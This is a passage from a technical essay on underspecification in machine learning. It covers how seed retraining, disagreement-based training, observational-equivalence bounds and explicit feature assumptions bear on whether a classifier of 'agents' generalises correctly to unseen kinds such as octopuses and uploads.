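Whether a network learns "H" (human form) or "O" (goal organisation) more easily is an empirical question, and a developer can investigate part of it without collecting new labels. She retrains the classifier on the same data, changing only the random choices made in training, and compares how the two versions classify octopuses. If the classifications differ, her data and training method did not determine them.

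### Underspecification and structural conflict

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues turned this comparison into a test with explicit checks. They start from a pipeline, which is the data, architecture and training procedure together. F* is the set of rules available to the pipeline whose in-distribution error is close to the lowest possible. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. Because it selects only for low in-distribution error, it may return the wrong member even when F* contains the right one. In the running example, all four rules in the table belong to F*.

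Many failures on new data have another cause, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis, perhaps because the doctors had used information that the photographs did not show, so a classifier that ignored it would have scored worse on the training distribution. In such a case, every good training run produces a classifier that relies on the ink, and all of these classifiers fail together on unmarked skin.

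The running example can also become a structural conflict. Suppose the developer misreads O for 5% of awake humans but always reads H correctly. "H" then has a lower in-distribution error than "O", so training will favour "H". Retraining would not expose this, because every run would favour "H".

Removing reliance on the ink lowers in-distribution accuracy, whereas an underspecified pipeline can often be given an extra constraint without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records and found that it relied partly on the time of day, to a degree that varied between runs. When they retrained it without timestamps, its in-distribution performance stayed the same.

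### An epidemic that two models fit equally well

Their simplest example involves no neural network. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Infected people transmit the disease at rate β and stay infectious for D days on average:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{I}{N}S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{I}{N}S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}$$

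At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1), and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5). In both cases infections double about every three and a half days.

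The later course depends on the product βD. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −βD·S/N, so S falls in proportion to exp(−βD·R/N) as people recover. By the end, everyone who caught the disease is in R. If z is their share of the population, then

$$z = 1 - e^{-\beta D z}$$

The product is 3 for the first pair of values and 1.4 for the second, with these results:

| β | D | Early growth rate | Infected at the peak | Eventually infected |
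|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | about 30% | about 94% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | about 5% | about 51% |

D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations and fitted β and D to its early stage by gradient descent. Because the model was exactly right, only the choice of parameters could make the forecasts wrong. The forecasts still varied widely with the starting value of D. A forecaster who always started from the same value would get the same forecast every time, but that agreement would not be evidence that the forecast was right.

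A more accurate count of the early cases would hardly help, so epidemiologists use studies of how long patients carry the virus to constrain D, and surveys of how often people meet to constrain β.

### The retraining test

For a neural network nobody can write down F* and inspect it, so D'Amour and colleagues draw a sample from it:

1. Train the classifier several times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. The seed is the number from which the computer generates its random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the examples.
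2. Confirm that all the runs score about equally on held-out cases from the training distribution.
3. Apply the same stress tests to every run. A stress test uses inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that the in-distribution test does not check.
4. Measure how widely the runs spread on each stress test, whether their in-distribution scores predict the differences, and whether the differences are systematic.

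A stress test can score subgroups of the ordinary test set separately, use data from a new source, or compare a classifier's answers on matched inputs. For a concept classifier, these could be two descriptions of the same person, one awake and one asleep. If classifiers from some training runs give different answers for the two descriptions and classifiers from other runs don't, training has not settled whether present activity affects the classification.

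The developer can do this test without labels. She may not know the right answers for an unseen kind of entity, but she can still count how many runs output "yes". If two runs classify the same octopus differently, one of them is wrong.

A small number of training runs can fail to reveal a rival rule. If one run in ten would learn the rival rule, the chance that none of ten runs learns it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes at least 29 runs.

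Step 2 needs some tolerance because equally good runs will usually score slightly differently on a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives the variance in error rate between runs of a yes/no classifier as about e/(2n), where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about 0.22 percentage points, so differences of that size need not mean that one run is better than another. The formula assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that among cases where 30% of runs answer "yes", for example, "yes" is right for 30%.

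Jordan also derives an estimate of how much of the spread is systematic. Let Var(err) be the variance between runs in the error rate on n test cases, and let εᵢ be the share of runs that get case i wrong. Then

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

estimates the variance that would remain with an unlimited supply of test cases. The term after the minus sign is the variance to expect if each run made its mistakes independently from case to case.

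If many runs classify 1,000 octopuses, and half the runs answer "yes" to every octopus while the other half answer "no", the runs have learned different rules. The variance across runs is 0.25, the subtracted term is 0.00025, and the estimated standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible. If every run answers at random for each octopus, the variance is 0.00025 and the estimate is zero. The error rate averaged across runs is 50% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. As long as all octopuses have the same correct label, the developer can compute the estimate from each run's share of "yes" answers without knowing the label.

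### What retraining has found

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 percentage points. The wider spread shows that the copies had learned to process pictures differently. The fall in accuracy alone would not show this, because it could have had a structural cause.

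In-distribution performance did little to predict which copies would cope. The clearest example is genetic, and there the arbitrary choice was which features to use. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a risk score needs only one from each cluster, and the choice hardly affects its accuracy. The experimenters used data on mostly British participants to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using different variants from the clusters. All did about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so picking the best score on British data would have been close to picking at random.

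A small stress test can exaggerate how much retrained copies of a classifier differ. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more there than on the ordinary test set, by more than the smaller number of images would explain (p = 0.007). Two copies had almost equally well-calibrated risk estimates on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed on the fifth. The evidence was mixed for a model of skin conditions. Its accuracy varied noticeably between training runs on two of the skin types, but chance could easily explain the variation on one (p = 0.29) and less easily on the other (p = 0.03).

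They found systematic differences between versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, the resulting models had similar test scores but differed in how strongly they associated professions with gender. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Among the 20 fine-tuned versions of one copy, the main pattern of disagreement was about stereotypes, such as whether "a man" and "a nurse" could be the same person.

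Jordan's results also support this picture. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and found that the apparent differences in quality between them were almost all noise. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points. He then trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the systematic standard deviation of their accuracy as 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The runs are about equally good in-distribution, so an ordinary test cannot show that they will differ elsewhere.

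The effect persists in recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with two billion parameters to 460 hours of clear recordings, using six random seeds. Error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from a similar source, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, which has more varied speakers. The seed that scored best on the held-out recordings scored worst on Common Voice. All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the variation remained with dropout turned off. To rule out evaluation noise, Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The sampling uncertainty shrank ninefold,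 but the spread between seeds barely changed.

When runs show such a spread, the one that does best on the stress test may not do best on other inputs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a network's answer provably stays the same under small changes to the input, and checked whether seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second. They did for handwritten digits, but for the Mars Frost dataset the correlation was as low as 31.1%. In the running example, a run that correctly calls octopuses agents may have learned "O", "O and S" or "A and B", and the last of these gives a different answer on uploads.

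### Larger models and more training data

Pretraining a model on a large general dataset before it learns the task did not remove the problem in a 2020 experiment, which suggests that small models and narrow data are not the only causes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of an image classifier that had already learned from 300 million pictures. Accuracy was higher throughout, but its standard deviation across the copies was still 0.001 on ordinary pictures and 0.019 on low-contrast ones.

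Ginjala and colleagues also found that when they expanded the training data to 960 hours and included harder recordings, the seed mattered less on most, though not all, of their measures of fairness between groups of speakers. The quantity of data alone does not explain this improvement, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings had increased the variation in their main fairness measure. The spread between seeds was also smaller with a model of eight billion parameters, at 0.06 points in-domain and 2.66 on Common Voice. Part of that reduction may come from their using three seeds instead of six, since fewer runs tend to span a smaller range.

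The best evidence that pretraining itself can be stable comes from *PolyPythias* (2025), which provides ten training runs for each of five sizes of language model. The runs mostly developed in similar ways, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with five of the ten seeds. Early on, all the models predicted words by overall frequency and so resembled one another. They then diverged as they began to use context, even though each was getting better at prediction. The larger models later became more similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

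This convergence was uneven. The models agreed well on common words and on words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and rare words. On the rarest words, they ended training further apart than they started. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the trend may have continued in larger models. Still, descriptions of uploads use rare words, or common words in rare senses, where convergence would probably come last.

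In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of different sizes to add numbers up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones, using hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size. In a second experiment, they partly reset language models 80 times and retrained them on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. The runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two clusters, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model relearned the answer format every time.

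So scale can make runs agree, and in these experiments they agreed on the rule that people wanted. However, addition has a universally accepted extension to longer numbers. A larger classifier of agents might converge just as firmly on "H", and every seed would then give the same answers, including the same wrong answers about octopuses.

### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

Agreement between training runs gives some reason to trust their answers. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that the rate at which two runs disagree on unlabelled in-distribution data nearly equals their error rate. The result also held on many kinds of out-of-distribution pictures, but not all. If it held for octopuses, two runs that always agreed about them would almost never be wrong.

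The calibration property behind Jordan's formula explains this. For a group of cases on each of which a share q of runs answer "yes", calibration means that "yes" is the right answer for a share q of the cases. Two random runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), since either one may be the run that answers "yes". A random run wrongly answers "yes" with probability q(1 − q) and wrongly answers "no" with the same probability, so its total error rate is also 2q(1 − q).

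If all members of an unseen kind have the same label, calibration holds only when every run already classifies them correctly, so the developer can't use it to show that the runs are right. If 70% of runs answer "yes" to every octopus, two runs disagree 42% of the time, but the error rate is 30% if octopuses are agents and 70% if they aren't. If every run answers "yes", disagreement is zero, but the error rate is either zero or 100%.

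Retrained classifiers can also agree because of how the developer retrained them. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad worked with Camelyon17, a benchmark in which a classifier has to recognise tumours in tissue images from new hospitals. The benchmark's creators had trained whole networks with ten seeds and found that accuracy on those hospitals varied widely. Teney and colleagues froze one of the trained networks and retrained only its final layer, a linear classifier. Accuracy on the test hospitals then barely varied, at 68.4% ± 0.1. But when they trained several final layers on the same frozen network and constrained them to use different features, some scored far above that figure and others far below it.

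Runs with different seeds agree because the usual training objective for a regularised linear classifier has a single best solution. Every seed leads to it, even if other solutions fit the labels almost as well. This happens when a developer trains a small final layer on top of a fixed language model. Her runs will agree about octopuses because they share the language model and the training objective, so she learns little from their agreement about other rules that fit her labels almost as well.

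A trained model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, asked three coding models to write programs from ambiguous instructions. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The tests expect the largest whole number, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote programs that return the largest number, whether whole or decimal. On the original versions of a benchmark of simple tasks, all ten attempts behaved identically and were wrong in 10% to 16% of cases. On deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions, this happened in 23% to 55% of cases.

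The experiment sampled answers from fixed models, so it doesn't measure what retraining would do, but it does show that consistent answers can come from a shared preference for one reading. Disagreement still has some value as a warning, since answers to the flawed instructions were on average 2.8 times as inconsistent as answers to the originals. In a reliability argument, disagreement about octopuses refutes the claim that training has settled the matter, and might be a reason for the classifier to abstain, but agreement doesn't show which rule the classifier settled on.

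### Training models to disagree

Retraining with different random seeds explores F* only incidentally. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their own test conservative, and suspect that varying the architecture, the learning rate or the way a pipeline represents its data would uncover many more rules. A more direct method is to search for rules that fit the labels but differ from one another.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated the gap with pictures made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a vehicle, an item of clothing and a house number. In the training data, any one tile was enough to predict the label. Networks trained in the ordinary way all relied on the digit. They were right 99.8% of the time when the digit was the only informative tile, and 50% of the time when one of the others was. Retraining would have suggested that the data had only one solution, although it had at least four.

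To find the others, they trained several networks at once and penalised them for depending on the same features. A network's input gradient, ∇f(x), records how its output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For each pair of networks, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$L = \cos^2\big(\nabla f_1(x), \nabla f_2(x)\big)$$

The penalty is 1 when two networks respond to the same changes and 0 when their gradients are at right angles. If we treat the five features of the running example as continuous, "H" responds only to the first and "O" only to the fourth, so the penalty for that pair is 0. When this penalty was used alone on pictures, the networks relied on different isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty that kept the gradients close to the ways real pictures vary. With eight networks and some fine-tuning,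 the best network for each tile scored 99.7% on digits, 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles, close to what training on each tile separately achieves.

Other methods use unlabelled examples from the new source. The procedure in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first as much as possible on the new inputs. In the running example, with "H" as the first model, it would look for a rule that answers "no" for sleepers and "yes" for octopuses, uploads and companies. One such rule that fits all four labels is "A and O", which counts something as an agent if it has goals and is acting now. The method would not select the developer's intended rule, "O", because it agrees with "H" about sleepers.

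Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, identify this as a hidden assumption. Maximal disagreement works best if the true rivals disagree on every new input, and the method in Lee et al.'s *Diversify and Disambiguate* works best if the rivals' answers are statistically unrelated. With the method of Daniels and colleagues, the user sets a minimum share of new inputs on which the rules differ, and training pushes the models apart only where they already disagree most. In their experiments, the method did well when the minimum was at or somewhat below the true share and poorly when it was too high. "H" and "O" differ on three of the four unseen kinds, so the true share is 75% if there are equal numbers of each kind. The developer would have to guess this figure before knowing which rules she is looking for.

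The counting argument guarantees that a flexible enough network can always represent a disagreeing model, so finding one is not informative in itself. A rival is informative if it relies on something that a reasonable person might take the concept to depend on. "A and O" does, but a rule that singles out octopuses by an odd combination of features does not. Teney and colleagues' second penalty is a rough substitute for this judgment in pictures, where unlabelled examples show which variations are natural.

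The developer still has to choose one model from the set of plausible rivals. Most of these methods assume that the user can obtain a few labels from the new source, and sometimes a few are enough. On the tumour images, accuracy on 1% of the new hospitals' images tracked accuracy on the rest almost perfectly. The developer could ask people to label some descriptions of uploads and keep the model that agrees with them. But uploads would then no longer be an unseen kind, and any conclusion about them would rest on those labels rather than on the classifier's training on humans, rocks, trees and thermostats.

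## Naming the assumption that decides unseen cases

Without labels for uploads, the developer has to choose among the surviving rules on some other basis. The count of 2²⁸ labellings may make her position look worse than it is, since nobody would propose most of them. But the difficulty remains even with only two rules, both smooth and easy to write down.

### Two curves on one window

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare the sine function with a polynomial that approximates it:

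$$P_1(x) = \sin x, \qquad P_2(x) = x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

The training inputs lie between −π and π, which is one full wave, and the two curves are never more than 0.007 apart there. Outside that range, the sine keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, while the polynomial reaches about 796 at x = 3π.

Two rules are ε-observationally equivalent on a window if their root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most ε:

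$$\sqrt{E_{x \sim D}\big[(P_1(x) - P_2(x))^2\big]} \leq \varepsilon$$

For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0016. Between π and 3π, the same measure of difference is about 230.

Now suppose that one of two such rules is correct and a learner has to work out which. She knows both formulas and has n training examples, each of which gives the correct rule's output plus random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. She may use any test T on these examples, including a comparison of training errors or cross-validation. Aguilar and colleagues prove that

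$$\min_{k \in \{1,2\}} \Pr[T = k \mid P_k \text{ is correct}] \leq \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The left side is the test's success rate in whichever of the two cases it handles worse.

To prove the bound, it is enough to limit the average of the two success rates, because the lower one cannot exceed it. For fixed inputs, each rule predicts a list of n outputs, which is a point in n-dimensional space. Let S be the distance between the two points. Noise scatters the observed outputs around the correct point equally in all directions, so the best test picks the nearer point. It fails only if the noise moves the outputs more than S/2 toward the wrong point, so its success rate is Φ(S/(2σ)). The inputs are random too, and the average of S² is at most nε². As a function of S², the success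 rate rises ever more slowly, so its average over inputs cannot exceed its value at the average S² (Jensen's inequality). Substituting nε² for S² gives the bound.

With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Training examples | Highest possible success rate in the worse case |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | above 0.999999 |

With 100 examples, no test does much better than a coin flip. With a million, the bound no longer limits anything in practice.

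Restricting the hypothesis class helps only if it rules out the sine or the polynomial, and a general preference for smooth functions rules out neither. Aguilar and colleagues observe that this problem and the no-free-lunch theorems have opposite remedies. Assuming smoothness is enough to escape the theorems, whereas data from slightly beyond the window can settle the choice between the two rules but do not help with the theorems.

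### What more data of the same sort can do

More data can in principle separate the sine from the polynomial, because the two differ slightly inside the window and averaging over enough examples reduces the noise below any fixed difference. They must differ there because both are analytic, meaning that a power series describes each function around every point, and two different analytic functions cannot agree exactly on an interval.

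Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, use a strong form of this property to prove that error outside the training region shrinks towards zero as noiseless data accumulate, for any test distribution within a specified larger region. They assume that the unknown function is holomorphic (analytic when extended to complex numbers), and they limit its size and how strongly it depends on each input. The region covered by the guarantee can be larger for smoother functions, but it has to shrink to guarantee faster convergence. They also cite a proof that extending a function of one variable in this way is ill-posed without a further constraint such as a limit on its size.

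Weaker assumptions give a range of answers. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption that a function's derivatives outside the training range are no larger than those inside it. On the window, the slopes of the sine and the polynomial both stay between −1 and 1. If the true curve's slope also stays within these limits outside the window, its value at 3π must lie between about −6.3 and 6.3. That excludes the polynomial but still leaves a wide range.

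Cross-validation often picks the wrong function even when noise is low. Aguilar and colleagues took 200 points from a sine curve between −π and 0, with noise of 0.01, and compared four candidates: a combination of sine and cosine, polynomials of degree seven and nine, and a straight line. Cross-validation in five rounds, each holding back a different fifth of the data, picked the sine and cosine in 244 of 300 runs (81.3%) and a polynomial in the other 56. The rate of correct picks stayed at about 80% when they varied the noise from 0.001 to 1.

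Aguilar and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting and think the noise is too low for their bound to matter. Whether it is too low depends on the polynomial. The candidates' coefficients are free, and a well-chosen polynomial of degree seven stays within 0.00001 of the sine on this window. For that pair and 200 points, the bound is 0.50. Cross-validation probably beat a coin flip because the polynomials, with eight or ten coefficients, fitted more of the noise than the sine and cosine, which need only two. If the true curve had been that degree-seven polynomial, cross-validation would still have picked the sine and cosine about as often, but that choice would have been wrong.

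The developer's position is harder still, because ε is zero for "H" (human form) and "O" (goal organisation), so the bound stays at 0.50 however many examples she collects. Smoothness doesn't help either, because a yes/no feature has no values between 0 and 1. She would need a source that occasionally produces a case on which the rules differ. If one description in 10,000 were of an octopus, a training set of 1,000 would contain no octopus about 90% of the time, while a set of 100,000 would almost always contain several.

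### Features, labels and model class

Aguilar and colleagues call the missing assumption a commitment and divide it into three parts. The feature map φ determines how the learner represents the input. The label map ψ is a reversible transformation of the output, such as taking its logarithm. The model class M is the set of functions h that may connect the two. A trained predictor then has the form

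$$\hat{f}(x) = \psi^{-1}\big(h(\varphi(x))\big), \qquad h \in M$$

To isolate the effect of the features, two identical networks were trained on the sine function, one with x as input and the other with the pair (sin x, cos x). Both had an error of 0.3% on the training window, measured relative to the average size of the true values. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% with x and 0.3% with the pair. The pair describes a point on a circle, and x and x + 2π give the same point, so every new input fell where the second network already had examples.

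Another experiment shows the role of the label map. The curves x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 one is 100 and the other is 262,144. The logarithm of x² is linear in log x, while the logarithm of 4^(x−1) is linear in x. Aguilar and colleagues fitted straight lines to noisy data from x² between x = 1 and x = 2. The error between x = 2 and x = 10 was 3.2% when they took logarithms of both input and label, but above 9,999% when they took the logarithm of the label only.

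Pretrained models also have built-in assumptions. TimesFM, a pretrained model for forecasting time series, continued the sine with an error of 8.9% without any special features, but it also continued data from the polynomial as a sine. The way users present the data also affects the predictions. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, had an error of 226.2% on the sine with x as input and 0.1% with sines and cosines as input, using the same weights. For a concept classifier built on a language model, the wording of the descriptions may therefore be part of the assumption.

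In the running example, the developer could replace the five digits with O alone. Sleepers, octopuses, uploads and companies would then have the same description as awake humans, and the classifier would answer "yes" for all of them. If she kept only H instead, octopuses, uploads and companies would have the same description as rocks and get "no". Either choice gives every unseen kind the same description as some kind in the training data, so such a match is no evidence that she has chosen the right features.

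Aguilar and colleagues also prove that the error outside the window is zero if the model class contains a function that gives the right answer on every input and the training data singles out that function. The proof is short because the condition on the model class already covers the unseen inputs. Without that condition, the data can single out a function that is wrong. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data from a quadratic curve, where the best fit is unique but still wrong. Neural networks often fail to meet even the uniqueness condition, since retraining them with new seeds produces different functions.

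### Evidence from DNA and tissue images

The sine experiment is artificial because the experimenters knew the answer before choosing the features. Aguilar and colleagues also tested classifiers on real data, with features chosen using knowledge of the subject.

Three versions of a classifier were trained on yeast DNA to predict whether a stretch of 300 DNA letters codes for a protein, then tested on five other organisms. Two standard versions used the letters and their positions. The third also used biological features: the three-letter rhythm of coding DNA, the rarity of "stop" signals within genes, and the mix of amino acids that the DNA would produce. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one. On *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the standard versions scored 0.459 and 0.445, slightly below chance. The version with biological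 features scored 0.750, and it also scored highest on every other organism.

Geneticists knew without any classifier that very different organisms read DNA in three-letter words with largely the same meanings, and the biological features encode this knowledge. However, the version with these features also did better on a yeast chromosome left out of training, scoring 0.962 against 0.745 and 0.776 for the standard versions. Part of its improvement on other species may therefore come from being a better classifier overall.

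The comparison on Camelyon17, the tumour benchmark, is cleaner because all versions scored at least 0.995 on the training hospitals. A network trained on unprocessed images scored 0.754 at an unseen hospital. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so Aguilar and colleagues used a model of how dyes absorb light to convert every image to the same reference stain colours. With this explicit assumption about staining, the score rose to 0.984 and its standard deviation across five random seeds fell from 0.059 to 0.001.

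In their control experiments, standardising the colour channels of each image separately scored 0.987 without using any knowledge of dyes. Applying one fixed colour change to all images lowered the score to 0.631. The results therefore support the assumption that overall colour differences between images are irrelevant to whether tissue is cancerous, but they don't show that the model of dye absorption was needed.

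### How correct features can fail

Correct features can fail with the wrong model class. Taking logarithms of both x and x² makes their relationship linear, but a neural network fitted to these logarithms had an error of 83.3% for x between 2 and 10, against 3.2% for a linear model, because nothing made the network continue in a straight line. Aguilar and colleagues found a similar result with real planets when they fitted orbital periods for planets close to their stars and predicted them for planets further out. Kepler's third law makes the logarithm of the period a linear function of the logarithms of orbital distance and stellar mass. With these features, the error was 3.8% for a linear model and 60.9% for a network. Linear models are not always better. For the curve sin x · cos 2x, with sines and cosines of x and 2x as features, a linear model had an error of about 82% and a network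 2.5%, because only the network could multiply features together.

Training may also fail to find a rule that the model class contains. In one task, labels repeated every 64 positions in a sequence. A transformer (the architecture of most language models) made no errors on positions beyond the training range when it received features with exactly that period. When it had to learn the period itself, it still made no errors within the training range, but its average error beyond that range was 66.7%.

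Even with the correct features, a classifier can fail on new cases if its examples cover too few combinations of those features. In an artificial task whose answer was the product of the sines of four angles, a network with the correct features and 81 examples did worse than always guessing the average. With 256 examples it explained 66% of the variation on new inputs, and with 625 it explained 99%. The number of examples required grew roughly as four to the power of the number of angles. The developer has labels for only four of the 32 possible descriptions, which is little evidence if the features of agency interact.

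Partly correct features can be worse than none. In another task with four interacting angles, the average error outside the window was 0.009 with the correct features for all four and 0.353 with none. With the correct features for only one, two or three angles, it was 0.503, 0.599 and 0.535. In a two-angle version, features whose frequency was 10% too low were still better than none, with an error of 0.258 outside the window, compared with 0.554 for no features and 0.008 for the exact ones. But inside the window, the error was lower with the wrong frequency (0.004) than with the right one (0.008), so choosing features by their fit there would have selected the wrong frequency.

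Something similar could happen if the developer removed human form from the descriptions but left present activity in. Training could no longer return "H" but might return "A and B" (acting now and living tissue). If she means "O", the classifier would now be right about octopuses and companies but wrong about sleepers, which "H" had classified correctly.

### Validation just outside the training window

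The sine and the polynomials diverge beyond the window, so a few labels from there can show which is right. In the experiment where cross-validation succeeded 81.3% of the time, Aguilar and colleagues also scored the four candidates on 100 points between 0 and π, just past the training data. The candidate with the lowest error there was the correct choice in all 300 runs, as judged by predictions between π and 3π.

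This validation strip was as wide as the training window, which is generous, so Aguilar and colleagues also tried narrower ones. If the gap between two rules grows by r per unit of distance, its root-mean-square value over a strip of width w is rw/√3. That value reaches ε, the most by which the rules may differ on the window, when w is √3·ε/r. In their experiment, this was about 0.5% of the window's width. A strip of roughly that width proved too narrow, and validating on it picked the right candidate only 57% to 69% of the time. The narrowest strip they tried that beat cross-validation was 5% of the window's width, with success rates of 82% for 25 points and 90% for 100. At 20%, the rate was about 99%. A strip has to be wide enough, and contain enough points, for the gap to stand out from the noise.

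The method also depends on which candidates are listed. A curve that follows the sine up to π and then flattens would also have passed the test. Labels from a strip show which candidates fail there, but they can't distinguish between candidates that differ only further out.

### What "just outside" could mean for kinds of entity

Someone has to choose a measure of distance between kinds of entity, whereas everyone agrees which points on a number line lie just beyond π. Researchers who map soil or vegetation face a related problem, because their models make predictions for places far from any measurement. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) treats extrapolation as a matter of degree. It compares how far the places where a model will make predictions are from the nearest training points with how far the validation points are from the nearest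 training points.

A developer could similarly count differing digits. Sleepers and octopuses each differ from awake humans in one digit, so they would be just outside the training data. Companies and uploads each differ from awake humans in two digits, but uploads differ from thermostats in only one, so an upload's nearest labelled neighbour is a non-agent.

These distances depend on the choice of features. If the developer replaces O with R (whether H and O match), octopuses are two digits away from awake humans. She can't avoid the choice by including every feature. Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that if all yes/no features definable from the original ones count equally, any two different descriptions agree on exactly half of them, so an octopus would be as similar to a rock as to a human.

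Kinds on which the rival rules disagree but people agree about the answer are more useful. The strip worked because its labels were available and the candidate rules differed there. Suppose the developer is confident that sleepers and octopuses are agents in her sense. Labelling sleepers "yes" eliminates "A and B", and labelling octopuses "yes" eliminates "H". The two rules that remain from the original table, "O" and "O and S" (goal organisation and a single body), both classify uploads as agents. But "O and B" (goal organisation and living tissue) also fits all six labels and classifies uploads as non-agents, so the two new labels don't settle the case of uploads.

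### Writing the assumption down

*A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) explains why the assumption has to be specific to its subject. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so chemists conclude that all bismuth does. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, but the same conclusion about all wax would be rash. The two inferences have the same form, but bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have similar physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Norton calls the fact that licenses an inference its material postulate.

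The developer of a concept classifier can write the assumption down by answering three questions. For example, the argument about sleepers and octopuses relied on the assumption that the classifier's answer does not depend on H or A.

1. **What does the assumption exclude?** It excludes "H", "A and B" and every other rule that uses either feature. Of the 268 million labellings that fit the four labels, 32 remain. All of them answer "yes" for sleepers and octopuses. Half answer "yes" for uploads and half answer "yes" for companies, so the assumption decides neither case.
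2. **What would refute it?** Different answers to a matched pair of descriptions, such as the same person awake and asleep, would refute it. If the classifier answers "yes" to both but the developer would say "no" for the sleeper, the classifier satisfies the assumption but does not match her concept.
3. **What supports it apart from the fit to the training data?** She might have removed H and A from the descriptions before training. That is good support if the other features do not reveal them, but a written description that mentions tentacles still shows that the entity is not human. For the concept itself, she can cite her definition of "agent" and her judgments about other cases.

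A test supports an assumption only if the assumption would probably have failed the test if it were false. Norton takes this idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo and gives the example of a lamp that won't light. Replacing the bulb is a good test of whether the bulb had burnt out, because a new bulb is unlikely to fix any other fault. Testing a classifier on a large and varied set of matched descriptions could be severe in this sense, but testing it on more awake humans and rocks is not.

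To extend the argument to uploads, the developer would have to add the assumption that living tissue does not matter. This assumption clearly excludes "O and B", for example, but it is harder to support because every undisputed agent has living tissue. The developer could use matched descriptions to test whether the classifier ignores tissue, but whether the concept should ignore it is a philosophical question.

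## Using invariance to rule out rival rules

Matched descriptions show what a trained classifier ignores. A developer can also influence what a classifier learns to ignore by collecting labelled data from several environments. Environments are sources of training data that differ in how some features relate to the label. If the label depends on certain features in the same way in every environment, a rule based on other features should hold in some environments and fail in others.

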